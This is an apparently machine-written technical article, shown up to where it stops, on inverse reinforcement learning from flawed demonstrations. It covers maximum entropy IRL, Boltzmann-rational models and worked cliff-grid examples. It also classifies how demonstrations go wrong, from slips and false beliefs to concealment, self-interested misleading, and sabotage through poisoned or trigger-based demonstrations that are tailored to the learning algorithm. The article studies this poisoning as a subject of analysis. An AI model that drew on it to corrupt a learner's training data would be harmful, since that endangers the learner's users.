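# Imperfect expert demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning, from honest mistakes to deliberate sabotage

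## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations, and where the inference relies on the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from recordings of what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives states or actions a numerical score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL instead searches for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. It suits tasks that people can perform but cannot easily specify. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, lane position and the safety of pedestrians. They wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently state how much weight to give each factor. Arora and Doshi (2018),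 in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early success in which engineers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

Demonstrators make mistakes, act from habit, differ in skill, pursue private goals and sometimes intend harm. To infer a reward from their actions, IRL must assume how those actions relate to what they want, and any error in that assumption carries over into the inferred reward.

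### States, policies and rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a cell on a grid or a stretch of road. An action is a choice available in that state, and the environment's transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a path is the sum of the rewards along it, often with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

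A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions offered as an example of how to do the task. The demonstrator is the person or system that produced it, and may be inexpert or dishonest.

In much of the work on IRL, the designer lists features of the environment that might matter (a collision, a mile of motorway, a left turn) and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. If w is the list of weights and f(path) is the list of each feature's total along a path, the return without discounting is w · f(path), the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. Averaging f over all the paths that a policy produces gives the policy's feature counts, which are how often it meets each feature on average. Two policies with the same feature counts therefore earn the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

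### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Imitation learning covers any method that learns behaviour from demonstrations. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) divides these methods into those that learn how an expert solves a task and those that learn why the expert behaves that way.

Behavioural cloning treats each recorded state as an input and the recorded action as the correct output, and fits a policy by supervised learning, without using a reward function. The learner doesn't need to try out actions in the environment, as it usually does in IRL. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that IRL assumes the learner can interact with the environment once it has a reward to train on.

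The well-known weakness of cloning is that the demonstrations cover only the states the demonstrator visited. In an example adapted from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot that grasps a cup slightly off-centre sees a view that no demonstration contains, chooses a poor action, and ends up in a state even less like those demonstrated. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this compounding error, in which small deviations accumulate until the learner has left the demonstrated behaviour altogether. The problem is less severe than older textbooks suggest. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent theory identifying settings where the guarantees for cloning do not worsen with the length of the task, and *Physical AI* reports tasks that learners solved from human demonstrations when competing reinforcement-learning methods could not.

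IRL answers the second question, and although this takes extra work, the reward it infers can transfer to new environments. Arora and Doshi argue that a slight change in the environment, such as in how often an action misfires, can make a copied policy useless while leaving the reward function as good as before, so the learner only has to plan again. Transfer becomes a drawback when the demonstrations are flawed. Cloning reproduces a mistake in roughly the situation where the demonstrator made it, whereas IRL treats the mistake as evidence of what the demonstrator wants, and the inferred reward carries that error into every new situation.

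### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Suppose the demonstrations are perfect and unlimited. They still do not determine the reward. Alipanah (2025), in *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, lists three reasons. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrated one. Multiplying a reward by any positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The third reason, potential shaping, is less obvious. Give every state an arbitrary number, and add to each step's reward the number of the state it enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Along a whole path these additions cancel except at the two ends, so every route between the same two points gains the same amount and the ranking of routes stays put. (With discounting, one multiplies the number of the entered state by the discount factor,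 and the optimal policy again survives.)

Ambiguity about the reward's scale or shaping is fairly harmless, because a learner that picks the wrong one will still behave well, though the all-zero reward is useless. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a worse ambiguity, in which many rewards agree on every state in the demonstrations but differ elsewhere in ways that change the best policy. The demonstrations can't show which of these rewards is correct.

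The learner therefore needs something besides the data to choose among the candidate reward functions. In IRL, it relies heavily on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's actions follow from the reward function. The early methods developed largely by weakening this assumption.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed optimal behaviour. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and needed a further rule to pick one. According to Alipanah, they chose the reward under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Abbeel and Ng did not try to recover the true reward. Their algorithm alternates between guessing reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops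 when some mixture of its policies comes close to the demonstrator's feature counts. Because matching feature counts means matching returns, the learner is guaranteed to do about as well as the demonstrator under the unknown true reward. Abbeel and Ng did not require the demonstrator to be optimal, but the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so a learner that matches a poor one does about as poorly.

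In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL, which preserves the ambiguity about the reward. It combines prior knowledge with the demonstrator's actions and returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. According to Gleave and Toyer, it has proved hard to scale beyond small environments.

### Maximum entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method that most later work builds on and that most of the attacks and repairs in later sections concern. Its data were GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and no single reward made all the trips optimal. Margin methods do badly on such data because they look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than everything else, and such a reward may not exist when the drivers are imperfect.

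Ziebart and colleagues kept the idea of matching feature counts. But many different distributions over paths have the same average counts, and some of them favour particular paths for no reason the features supply. So they chose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the matching constraint allows. Solving that constrained problem gives a definite formula. In an environment without randomness,

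P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add to one. Each weight in w starts life as a Lagrange multiplier, the price of violating one matching constraint, and turns out to play the part of a reward weight. Two paths with equal reward have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7. This is the behavioural model. It is a close relative of the Boltzmann-rational model, which applies the same exponential rule to single actions.

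The learner now looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

L(w) = w · f_demo − log Z(w)

where f_demo stands for the average feature totals in the demonstrations. To climb this function one needs its slope. The first term contributes f_demo. The second contributes the sum over paths of f(path) × exp(w · f(path)) / Z(w), which is just the average feature totals under the model itself. Hence

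gradient of L = f_demo − f_model

or, in words, the demonstrated feature counts minus the model's. If the demonstrators use motorways more than the model does, the motorway weight goes up. When the two sets of counts agree the gradient is zero and learning stops. For deterministic environments the function has a single summit (possibly a flat one), so the climb cannot get stuck on a lesser peak.

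In each round, the learner uses the current weights to work backwards from the goal and compute a "soft" value for every state. This value pools the exponentiated rewards of all the ways onward, whereas ordinary planning keeps only the best. The soft values give a probability for each action, and a forward pass from the start then yields the expected number of visits to each state and so the model's feature counts. The learner subtracts these from the demonstrator's feature counts, adjusts the weights and repeats. Because the algorithm doesn't have to list paths one by one, it could be used on a road network of more than 300,000 segments. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that, under stated assumptions, the recursive logit model of route choice from transport research uses the same backward recursion.

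Gleave and Toyer show that when the environment is random, simply multiplying the formula by the transition probabilities can make a path that relies on a lucky outcome very likely if its reward is high enough, as though the demonstrator could choose to be lucky. Maximum causal entropy IRL, the later version, which they derive in their primer, fixes this by measuring only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices given what the demonstrator knew at the time. In deterministic environments the two versions coincide.

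On the taxi data, the method's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes drivers took, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. However, Ziebart and colleagues first discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, so the remaining data were cleaner than real driving in Pittsburgh. The score also measures prediction, which Tran and colleagues insist is different from recovering preferences. They argue that a reward that reproduces today's traffic may still wrongly predict how drivers would respond to a new toll or a closed road.

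### Two routes past a cliff

A small example makes the dependence on the demonstrator visible. A grid has a start, a goal and a cliff, and just two routes connect start and goal. The short route takes 6 steps and crosses 4 cells on the cliff edge. The long route takes 10 steps and crosses none. The true reward is −1 per step and −2 per edge cell, so the short route totals −6 − 8 = −14 and the long route −10. Under the maximum entropy model the short route has probability

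exp(−14) / (exp(−14) + exp(−10)) = 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.018

which means that a demonstrator who fits the model takes the dangerous route in 1.8% of demonstrations.

Now let a learner try to recover the edge penalty. It runs into ambiguity at once. The long route saves 4 edge cells and costs 4 extra steps, so only the difference between the edge penalty and the step cost affects behaviour; a step cost of 3 with an edge penalty of 5 would be a different demonstrator, but a step cost of 3 with a penalty of 4 would be indistinguishable from the true one. Hold the step cost fixed at 1. If a share p of the demonstrations takes the short route, the penalty that makes the model's counts match is

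penalty = 1 + ¼ × ln((1 − p) / p)

With p at 1.8%, this returns the correct penalty of 2. If 10% of the demonstrations take the short route instead, the full set crosses an average of 0.4 edge cells per demonstration, while the model with a penalty of 2 crosses only 0.07. The gradient is therefore positive, and the edge weight rises from −2 until it settles at about −1.55, where the model also crosses 0.4 on average.

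| Share taking the short route | Average edge cells | Inferred edge penalty | Better route under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.07 | 2.00 | long |
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.55 | long |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.27 | long |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.00 | neither |
| 75% | 3.0 | 0.73 | short |

Each of the first few bad demonstrations lowers the inferred penalty more than later ones do. Raising the share of demonstrations that take the short route from 1.8% to 10% lowers the penalty by 0.45, while going from 10% to 50% lowers the penalty by only another 0.55. Because a route's probability depends exponentially on its reward, the short route is so improbable under the true reward that seeing it even a modest number of times is strong evidence against a high penalty.

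Whether the damage matters depends on what one measures. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the values of the learned and the true policy under the true reward, since very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. By that standard, an inferred penalty of 1.55 is harmless on this grid, because the learner's best route is still the long way round. Beyond 50% the preferred route reverses. But the reward was inferred so that it could be used elsewhere. On a second grid, where the safe route takes 13 steps and the dangerous one is unchanged, the true totals are −13 and −14, so the safe route is still better. With a penalty of 1.55, the dangerous route totals about −12.2, so the learner walks along the cliff, even though the same error did not change its route on the first grid.

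A flawless demonstrator also causes trouble, because the size of the inferred reward depends on how often people err. If nobody ever takes the short route, the formula has no finite answer and the penalty grows without limit. In practice, some regularisation, a built-in preference for small weights, stops this growth. Ziebart and colleagues used an algorithm with that effect.

### What a fraction of bad demonstrations does

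Maximum entropy IRL takes in the demonstrations only through their average feature counts, which gives a simple rule for contaminated data. Let delta be the fraction of demonstrations that are bad, for whatever reason. Then

average counts = (1 − delta) × good counts + delta × bad counts

or equivalently, the average moves away from the good counts by delta times the difference between bad and good. Abbeel and Ng had the same arithmetic in 2004 for a policy that tosses a biased coin once, at the start, and then follows one of two other policies throughout. Alipanah applies it to a data set in which some of the demonstrators are hostile.

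Suppose that on the first grid the good demonstrations all take the long route (10 steps, no edge cells) and the bad ones all take the short route (6 steps, 4 edge cells). With delta at 0.1, the average shifts by a tenth of the difference between the routes, to 9.6 steps and 0.4 edge cells, and the inferred penalty is 1.55, as in the table. The rule also shows why delta alone is a poor measure of the harm. Bad demonstrations shift the average by delta times the full difference when they all deviate from the good ones in the same way, but they hardly move it, however many there are, when they meet each feature about as often as the good ones do.

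If the learner reproduces the mixed counts, its expected return also changes linearly with delta, because returns are weighted sums of counts. On this grid, the true expected return would fall from −10 to −10.4 at a delta of 0.1, and to −12 at 0.5. Alipanah uses this linearity to prove that an attacker does the most harm by submitting demonstrations with the lowest possible true return. The proof assumes that the learner matches the mixed counts. If the learner instead infers the reward and then trains a policy to maximise it, the true return on this grid stays at −10 for every delta below one half and drops to −14 just above it.

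Averaging also discards which person gave which demonstration. Suppose there are two groups of ten people, and each person records ten demonstrations. In the first group, everyone takes the short route once. In the second, one person always takes it and the other nine never do. The demonstrations average 0.4 edge cells in both groups, so maximum entropy IRL infers the same penalty of 1.55. That may well be correct for the first group, whose members would then mind the edge somewhat less than the learner's designer supposed, but it doesn't describe anyone in the second.

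## The kinds of imperfection and what separates them

In the second of those two groups, one person always takes the short route past the cliff. That person might be careless, misinformed, in a hurry to get paid, or hoping the learner will fall off. Maximum entropy IRL infers the same penalty in every case, but the remedy depends on the reason for the behavior.

Suppose that people teach a robot arm to put cups on a shelf, most of them by steering it with a joystick. Their demonstrations can go wrong in at least eleven ways:

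- Recording error: the camera misses the moment when the gripper closes.
- Slip of execution: the operator means to lift the cup and presses the wrong button.
- Bounded planning: the operator puts the first cup at the front of the shelf, then has to move it to fit the second one behind.
- False belief or bias: the operator thinks that the steel cups are china and moves them very slowly.
- Low skill: a beginner knows where the cup should go but keeps overshooting the shelf.
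- Low effort: an operator paid per recording leaves the cup anywhere on the shelf and starts the next one.
- A demonstration the learner's body cannot copy: someone demonstrates by hand and hooks two cups on one finger, but the robot has a two-pronged gripper.
- Teaching by exaggeration: the operator swings the cup in a huge arc around a laptop to make it obvious that cups must not pass over it.
- Concealment: a packing firm adds pointless movements so that a rival's robot, watching, can't work out the firm's priorities.
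- Self-interested misleading: one of several flatmates mildly prefers the low shelf and always uses it, knowing that the robot will average everyone's demonstrations.
- Sabotage: the operator balances cups on the very edge so that the robot will learn to break them.

These kinds of imperfection differ in where the error enters, whether it is random or systematic, whether the demonstrator responds to the learner, and what the demonstrator wants the learner to end up doing.

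### Where the error enters

The demonstrator has a goal and a belief about the situation, makes a plan, and acts on it. A sensor records the action. An error in the goal, belief, plan, action or sensor can change the recording.

If the sensor is at fault, the demonstrator may have done nothing wrong. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car trying to merge onto a motorway while other traffic blocks its view of the car it must model. In another example, a robot working beside a fruit picker can't observe how hard the person grips ripe and unripe fruit. They distinguish these cases from one in which the expert misperceives their own situation. In that case, the recording is accurate but the expert's belief is wrong, so the learner has to explain each action by where the expert thought they were.

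*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes outright errors, such as pressing the wrong joystick button, from suboptimal choices, such as taking a longer path to the goal. Pressing the wrong button departs from the operator's plan, whereas the longer path may be what the operator planned. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator rarely makes errors that lose a lot of reward, but a real operator may press the wrong button about as often beside a cliff as in an open field. Slips can therefore cause more serious errors than the Boltzmann model predicts, and IRL then infers that the demonstrator cares little about avoiding the cliff.

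Demonstrators who make an "error" in the goal are still pursuing what they want. The operator who leaves cups anywhere has a reward function that includes a dislike of effort, and IRL may recover that function quite accurately. The mistake is to assume that the robot should have it too. With sabotage, IRL recovers neither the task's reward nor the saboteur's, because a saboteur cares about what the robot will do later and no feature of the recorded path measures that.

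### Demonstrations the learner's body cannot copy

The person who hooks two cups on one finger makes no error at any of these points, but the robot has no such finger. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, treat this as a separate problem from low quality. It arises when equipment records people's own hand movements without a robot, because nothing then keeps the movements within the robot's abilities. Speed alone can make a demonstration impossible for the robot to copy. In one of their simulated tasks, ten demonstrations follow a path slowly, and ten more follow nearly the same path faster than the learner can move.

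Maximum entropy IRL can have no solution for such demonstrations. Suppose a long-legged demonstrator on the cliff grid covers the long route in 5 strides, and the learner has to infer the step penalty as well as the edge penalty. The learner's own routes take 6 or 10 steps, so no mixture of them averages 5. The gradient for the step weight never reaches zero, and the inferred step penalty grows until regularisation stops it. The resulting reward penalises every step heavily, although the demonstrator took fewer steps only because of longer legs.

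Takebayashi and colleagues give less weight to demonstrated movements that the robot probably can't make. While the robot practises, a neural network learns to reconstruct the robot's own changes of state. The same network is then used to reconstruct the demonstrated changes. A demonstrated movement gets a weight of 1 if its reconstruction error is below a lower threshold and 0 if the error is above an upper threshold. Between the two, the weight falls linearly as the error grows. Strictly, the error measures how familiar a movement is, so a movement that the robot could make but hasn't tried also gets a low weight at first, which rises only as the robot's experience widens.

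Other methods repair the demonstration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe one that searches the learner's own experience for a short detour that rejoins the expert's path a few steps later. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) proposes repeatedly turning the reference motion into one the robot can follow.

### Random and systematic errors

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) combines random and systematic error in one model. Each demonstrator acts on a perceived reward,

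perceived reward = (true weights + personal error) · features

and chooses actions with some randomness around it. The personal error pushes in the same direction every time.

The cliff grid shows why the difference matters. Suppose a demonstrator fits the maximum entropy model with the true edge penalty of 2, except that they choose the route by coin toss on a fifth of trips. Overall, they take the short route on about 11% of trips, and the learner infers a penalty of 1.51. Even if they tossed the coin on every trip, this would remove the inferred preference for the long route but not reverse it.

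Someone who sincerely but wrongly thinks that the penalty for an edge cell is 0.5 takes the short route along the cliff on 88% of trips. The learner infers a penalty of exactly 0.5 and rates the cliff route higher. The recordings don't look unusually noisy, because the person fits the behavioural model perfectly, but with the wrong weights.

More demonstrations from the same people help in neither case, since they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Random error is harmless when the behavioural model already allows for the right amount of it in the right situations. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) proposes a behavioural model that covers systematic errors. It argues that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain people's behaviour even when researchers know the reward, it can't recover the correct reward from that behaviour.

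Some behaviour that looks random has a purpose. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), novices used a robot to put toppings on ice cream. Some shook the topping jar slightly to test whether the gripper held it, and some poured out a few toppings to check that the jar was in the right place. The study concludes that perfect demonstrations with added noise are a poor substitute for real human ones. Even so, researchers often create their imperfect data artificially. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) deleted 20% of the observations from each demonstration to imitate recording gaps, and added uniform noise to expert actions to produce data sets in which 30% or 50% of the demonstrations failed. These changes are a reasonable imitation of faulty sensors and unsteady hands, but they don't represent a demonstrator's false beliefs or motives.

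Apparent noise can also come from the learner's model. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) studies robots whose candidate rewards may omit a feature the person cares about. A person who acts flawlessly on that feature will look erratic to such a robot. Arora and Doshi reproduce an outdoor navigation example in which the expert takes such a wide detour that no planner using the given features would choose that path. A method that assumes the expert is optimal then has to overestimate the reward for crossing the ground along it.

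### Demonstrators who respond to the learner

Maximum entropy IRL treats demonstrations as independent draws from one fixed policy. This assumption is reasonable for taxi drivers recorded by GPS as they work, but less so for a teacher.

Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, model teaching as a loop. The teacher watches some of the robot's attempts, estimates what it can now do, and chooses the next demonstration accordingly. Sena and Howard score the teacher by the share of the task that the robot has learned to perform, divided by the number of demonstrations. They examine three common failures. A demonstration may be incorrect, meaning that it isn't an example of the task at all. A teacher who overestimates the robot stops too early and leaves some situations undemonstrated. A teacher who underestimates it keeps supplying near-copies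 of earlier demonstrations. (Sena and Howard call these copies "ambiguous", though "redundant" would be closer.)

A teacher who overestimates or underestimates the robot can spoil a data set even if every demonstration is flawless. Underestimating it can lead the teacher to record near-copies of the same demonstration, which Sena and Howard expect to waste time without doing much damage. Near-copies do more harm in maximum entropy IRL, because it averages over the demonstrations. If a driving teacher demonstrates an emergency stop twenty times to be safe, the repetition makes emergency stops look desirable.

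Honest demonstrators also change for reasons unrelated to teaching strategy. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticize most models of humans in reinforcement learning as static. They argue that people learn about the system as they use it, and that their energy and motivation may vary.

A teacher who adapts demonstrations to help the learner can still mislead it. Suppose the cliff grid has a third route, 14 steps long and well inland. To stress the danger of the edge, a teacher takes this route on half the trips and the 10-step route on the other half. A learner designed to account for such emphasis could infer the danger. Maximum entropy IRL instead infers that steps carry no penalty, because the two routes differ only in length and appear equally often, and a robot trained on that reward has no reason to prefer the shorter route.

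The demonstrator also does not have to see the learner to respond to it. Someone who knows which algorithm will use a public data set can upload recordings chosen for how that algorithm will process them. A saboteur can therefore tailor demonstrations to the learner even with only one chance to contribute.

### Intent and effect

Most demonstrators want the learner to do the task well. An operator paid per recording may not care, and a taxi driver may not know that there is a learner. A demonstrator who conceals their goal wants the learner to stay uncertain about it, while one who misleads the learner out of self-interest wants it to act in a way that benefits them.

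A strategic demonstrator shapes demonstrations to influence what the learner infers, for the demonstrator's own ends. A malicious demonstrator aims to make the learner fail or do harm. A teacher who deliberately exaggerates to help the learner is neither.

Intent doesn't settle the effect. Return to the person who thinks that an edge cell costs 0.5, and suppose the reason is a belief that the cliff has a railing. A second person knows that there is no railing, wants the learner to fall, and copies the first person's trips exactly. The recordings are now identical, so the feature counts are identical and the inferred penalty is 0.5 both times. No cleverer algorithm would help, because any method whose only input is the recordings must treat the two people alike. Separating them takes outside information. One could tell both that there is no railing and see who changes route. (Real saboteurs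 may be less careful and leave traces in the data.)

Hostile demonstrations can also do less harm than honest ones. On the cliff grid, a saboteur who supplies a tenth of the demonstrations, all along the short route, doesn't change the learner's route. If all the demonstrators are honest but six in ten wrongly believe the cliff has a railing, the learner prefers the short route along the cliff.

Intent matters more for predicting what the demonstrator will do next. An honest person who learns the truth about the railing stops making the error. If the designer starts filtering out short routes, the saboteur has a reason to look for harmful demonstrations that pass the filter.

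### How researchers have classified faulty demonstrations

Alipanah sorts demonstrators into three classes, mainly by intent. Suboptimal and noisy demonstrators are cooperative, but sensor noise, randomness in the environment, fatigue or lapses of attention degrade their data. Strategic and deceptive demonstrators have their own objectives. Alipanah's examples include several people who share a learning assistant and mislead it for their own benefit, a "cognitive" radar that acts suboptimally to hide its aims from an observer, and an actor who chooses actions to lead an audience to a desired conclusion. Malicious demonstrators, whom Alipanah studies in attack experiments, poison the training data. They may aim to make the learner worse in general or to make it fail only when a specific trigger appears, such as a rare road sign that disrupts a car's otherwise perfect driving.

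This division is useful for deciding whom to trust, but its first class is too broad. It groups the person who believes there is a railing with the person whose thumb slipped, even though a systematic error can reverse the inferred preference and a random one may only weaken it. The exaggerating teacher, who is both deliberate and cooperative, has no obvious place, and neither does the operator who cuts corners for money without caring what the robot infers. The division also leaves out physical differences between demonstrator and learner. Under malicious intent, Alipanah also mentions an adversary who tampers with the states the learner observes during training and who needn't be a demonstrator. The intent is hostile, but the error enters at the sensor, so classifying errors by intent can't replace classifying them by where they enter.

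Surveys of the field have tended to group faulty demonstrations by symptom rather than by cause. Arora and Doshi, for example, largely sort them into suboptimal actions, noise, failures to complete the task, and paths much longer than they should be. They treat imperfect perception under a separate heading and have no class for intent. Grouping by symptom helps an engineer choose an algorithm, but an overlong path could come from poor planning, from a false belief that a bridge is closed, or from concealment.

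The 2025 taxonomy by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis classifies methods, and it covers flaws only as challenges that those methods address. It separates explicit imitation, in which the learner sees states and actions, implicit imitation, in which it sees only states, and IRL. Six of the reviewed works are labelled "expert suboptimality", but the expert could be perfect in two of them. One deals with a recording error, in which poor annotators or faulty automatic labelling produce wrong action labels, and the other deals with an expert whose actions the learner can't perform. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis rightly list multi-modality separately, since two drivers who overtake on different sides may both be driving well. Their challenges do not include deception or sabotage, and Sena and Howard also assume a teacher who wants the robot to learn when they describe three teaching failures.

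*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says more about motive, although it concerns people who judge an AI system's behaviour rather than demonstrate their own. It separates harmful goals, which people can pursue "either innocently or maliciously", from mistakes due to limited time, attention or care, from an incomplete view of the situation, and from tasks too hard to judge. It classes careless mistakes as a tractable problem and the difficulty of judging hard tasks as a fundamental one. It also covers low effort, which the other classifications miss, noting that evaluators paid per example have an incentive to cut corners. Since evaluators don't perform the task, it has no category for clumsy movements or for demonstrators whose bodies the learner can't copy.

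None of these classifications asks all four questions. The table below covers all eleven kinds, with the typical intent for each.

| Kind | Cause | What the demonstrator wants from the learner | Part of the IRL assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording error | Faulty or blocked sensor | Success at the task | The recording matches what happened |
| Slip of execution | Momentary lapse | Success at the task | Costlier errors are rarer |
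| Bounded planning | Looking only a few steps ahead | Success at the task | Choices reflect the reward of the whole path |
| False belief or bias | Wrong picture of the world or skewed judgement | Success at the task | The demonstrator knows the situation and weighs it correctly |
| Low skill | Lack of practice or control | Success at the task | One level of error fits every demonstrator |
| Low effort | Boredom or payment per recording | Nothing in particular | The demonstrator's reward is the task's reward |
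| Body the learner cannot copy | Different limbs, speed or strength | Success at the task | Demonstrator and learner have the same actions and transition probabilities |
| Teaching by exaggeration | Wish to make a point clear | Success at the task | Demonstrators choose actions for their return, not their message |
| Concealment | Wish for secrecy | Uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward | Demonstrators act as they would unobserved |
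| Self-interested misleading | Private stake in what the learner does | Behaviour that favours the demonstrator | Demonstrations show the strength of real preferences |
| Sabotage | Hostility to the learner or its users | Failure or harm | Demonstrations are sincere examples of the task |

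## The view that flawed demonstrations are good behaviour plus noise

Most IRL methods handle all eleven kinds of imperfection by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to do the task well and that any deviation from good performance is noise. This assumption is false for a saboteur and doubtful for an operator paid per recording. It has lasted because it fits much of ordinary human error.

The case for treating flawed demonstrations as good behaviour plus noise rests on two claims about how skilled people err. First, they err often, but their errors don't all point the same way. One driver misses a turning, and another brakes late. Second, they err less when more is at stake. A taxi driver will take a road that adds ten seconds without much thought, but seldom one that adds twenty minutes. If both claims are true, the designer doesn't need to know why any particular error happened, only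 how quickly errors become rarer as they become more serious, which a single number can express.

More data then removes the scatter. Ziebart and colleagues note that a sample's average feature counts approach the demonstrators' true averages as recordings accumulate, and that the bound on the remaining error grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A designer can therefore list many candidate features without needing many more demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer add that if an adversary could pick the true distribution of behaviour from all those that fit the measured averages, predicting with the highest-entropy distribution would keep the expected log loss (a penalty for having given low probability to what happened) as small as possible.

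### From perfect experts to Boltzmann-rational ones

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally. Taken literally, this assumption means that one wrong turn by a driver can rule out the true reward, because no optimal driver would have made it.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the ban on errors with odds against them. In their model, the demonstrator in state s takes action a with probability

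P(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions b of exp(beta × Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking a and acting optimally ever after. This is the Boltzmann-rational model. Beta, the rationality parameter, expresses the learner's confidence that the demonstrator picks good actions. Only differences in Q matter: an action worth one unit less than another is exp(beta) times less likely. At the fork on the cliff grid, where the short route totals −14 and the long one −10, the demonstrator takes the short route on 50% of trips if beta is 0, 12% if it is 0.5, 1.8% if it is 1 and 0.03% if it is 2.

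The formula literally describes good behaviour plus noise. It gives the exact choice probabilities of a demonstrator who misjudges each Q by an independent random error, drawn from a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and takes whichever action then looks best. As beta grows, the errors shrink towards zero and the demonstrator approaches a perfect expert. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's approach is a special case of their own, in which the expert is optimal and the learner reports the single most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

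They also tested the model on demonstrators who did not follow it. In random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, one demonstrator was a reinforcement-learning program stopped shortly before it had found the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method inferred rewards closer to the truth than the older algorithm did for both demonstrators, and its policies lost less reward. So the exponential rule can be useful without being exactly right, at least when demonstrators are nearly optimal, as both of these were.

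### Soft value iteration

Ramachandran and Amir's Q assumes that a demonstrator who may just have erred will never err again. Maximum entropy IRL drops that assumption and allows for later errors too, through the backward recursion known as soft value iteration. With beta written out, the steps are:

1. Give the goal a soft value V of 0.
2. For each action in every other state, set Q(s, a) to the immediate reward plus the V of the next state, or its average V if the next state is random.
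3. Set V(s) to (1/beta) × the logarithm of the sum of exp(beta × Q(s, a)) over all actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.
5. Give each action the probability exp(beta × (Q(s, a) − V(s))).

Step 3 combines the values of the possible routes into a single soft value. At the fork, with beta at 1, the soft value is log(e⁻¹⁴ + e⁻¹⁰) = −9.98, slightly above the better route's −10. The short route's probability is then exp(−14 + 9.98), or 1.8%, as before.

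The pooling matters more where routes branch. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. Under Ramachandran and Amir's action-by-action model, a driver chooses evenly between the two first roads, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Under the soft model, the shared road has a higher value because two good routes lie beyond it, so the driver takes it two times in three and each route gets a third. On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the action-by-action model scored 77.3% for its predicted routes, only 1.5 points below the soft model, but the soft model gave a typical trip nearly three times the probability.

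### Slips that ignore the stakes

Suppose a demonstrator chooses perfectly except for slipping on 1% of moves, regardless of the consequences. A slip loses 2 units of reward in an open field and 100 at a cliff edge. If each place offers one right move and one wrong one, a learner with beta set to 1 infers the same loss for both slips, ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.6. Random slips therefore flatten the inferred reward, more than doubling the loss in the open field and cutting the loss at the cliff edge to about a twentieth.

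Slips in the choice of route do the same. The demonstrator who tossed a coin on a fifth of trips lowered the inferred edge penalty from 2 to 1.51. Defenders of the noise view can reasonably reply that the model should include the slips. That demonstrator took the short route on 11.4% of trips. Coin tosses account for 10 percentage points, and the remaining 1.4 points come from the 80% of trips with a real choice. Dividing 1.4 by 80 gives the original 1.8%, and the penalty comes back to 2. But the correction is sensitive to the assumed slip rate. A designer who assumes 18% gets a penalty of 1.87, and one who assumes 22% gets 2.29. At 23% there is no finite answer, because the assumed coin tosses alone would produce more short trips than were recorded.

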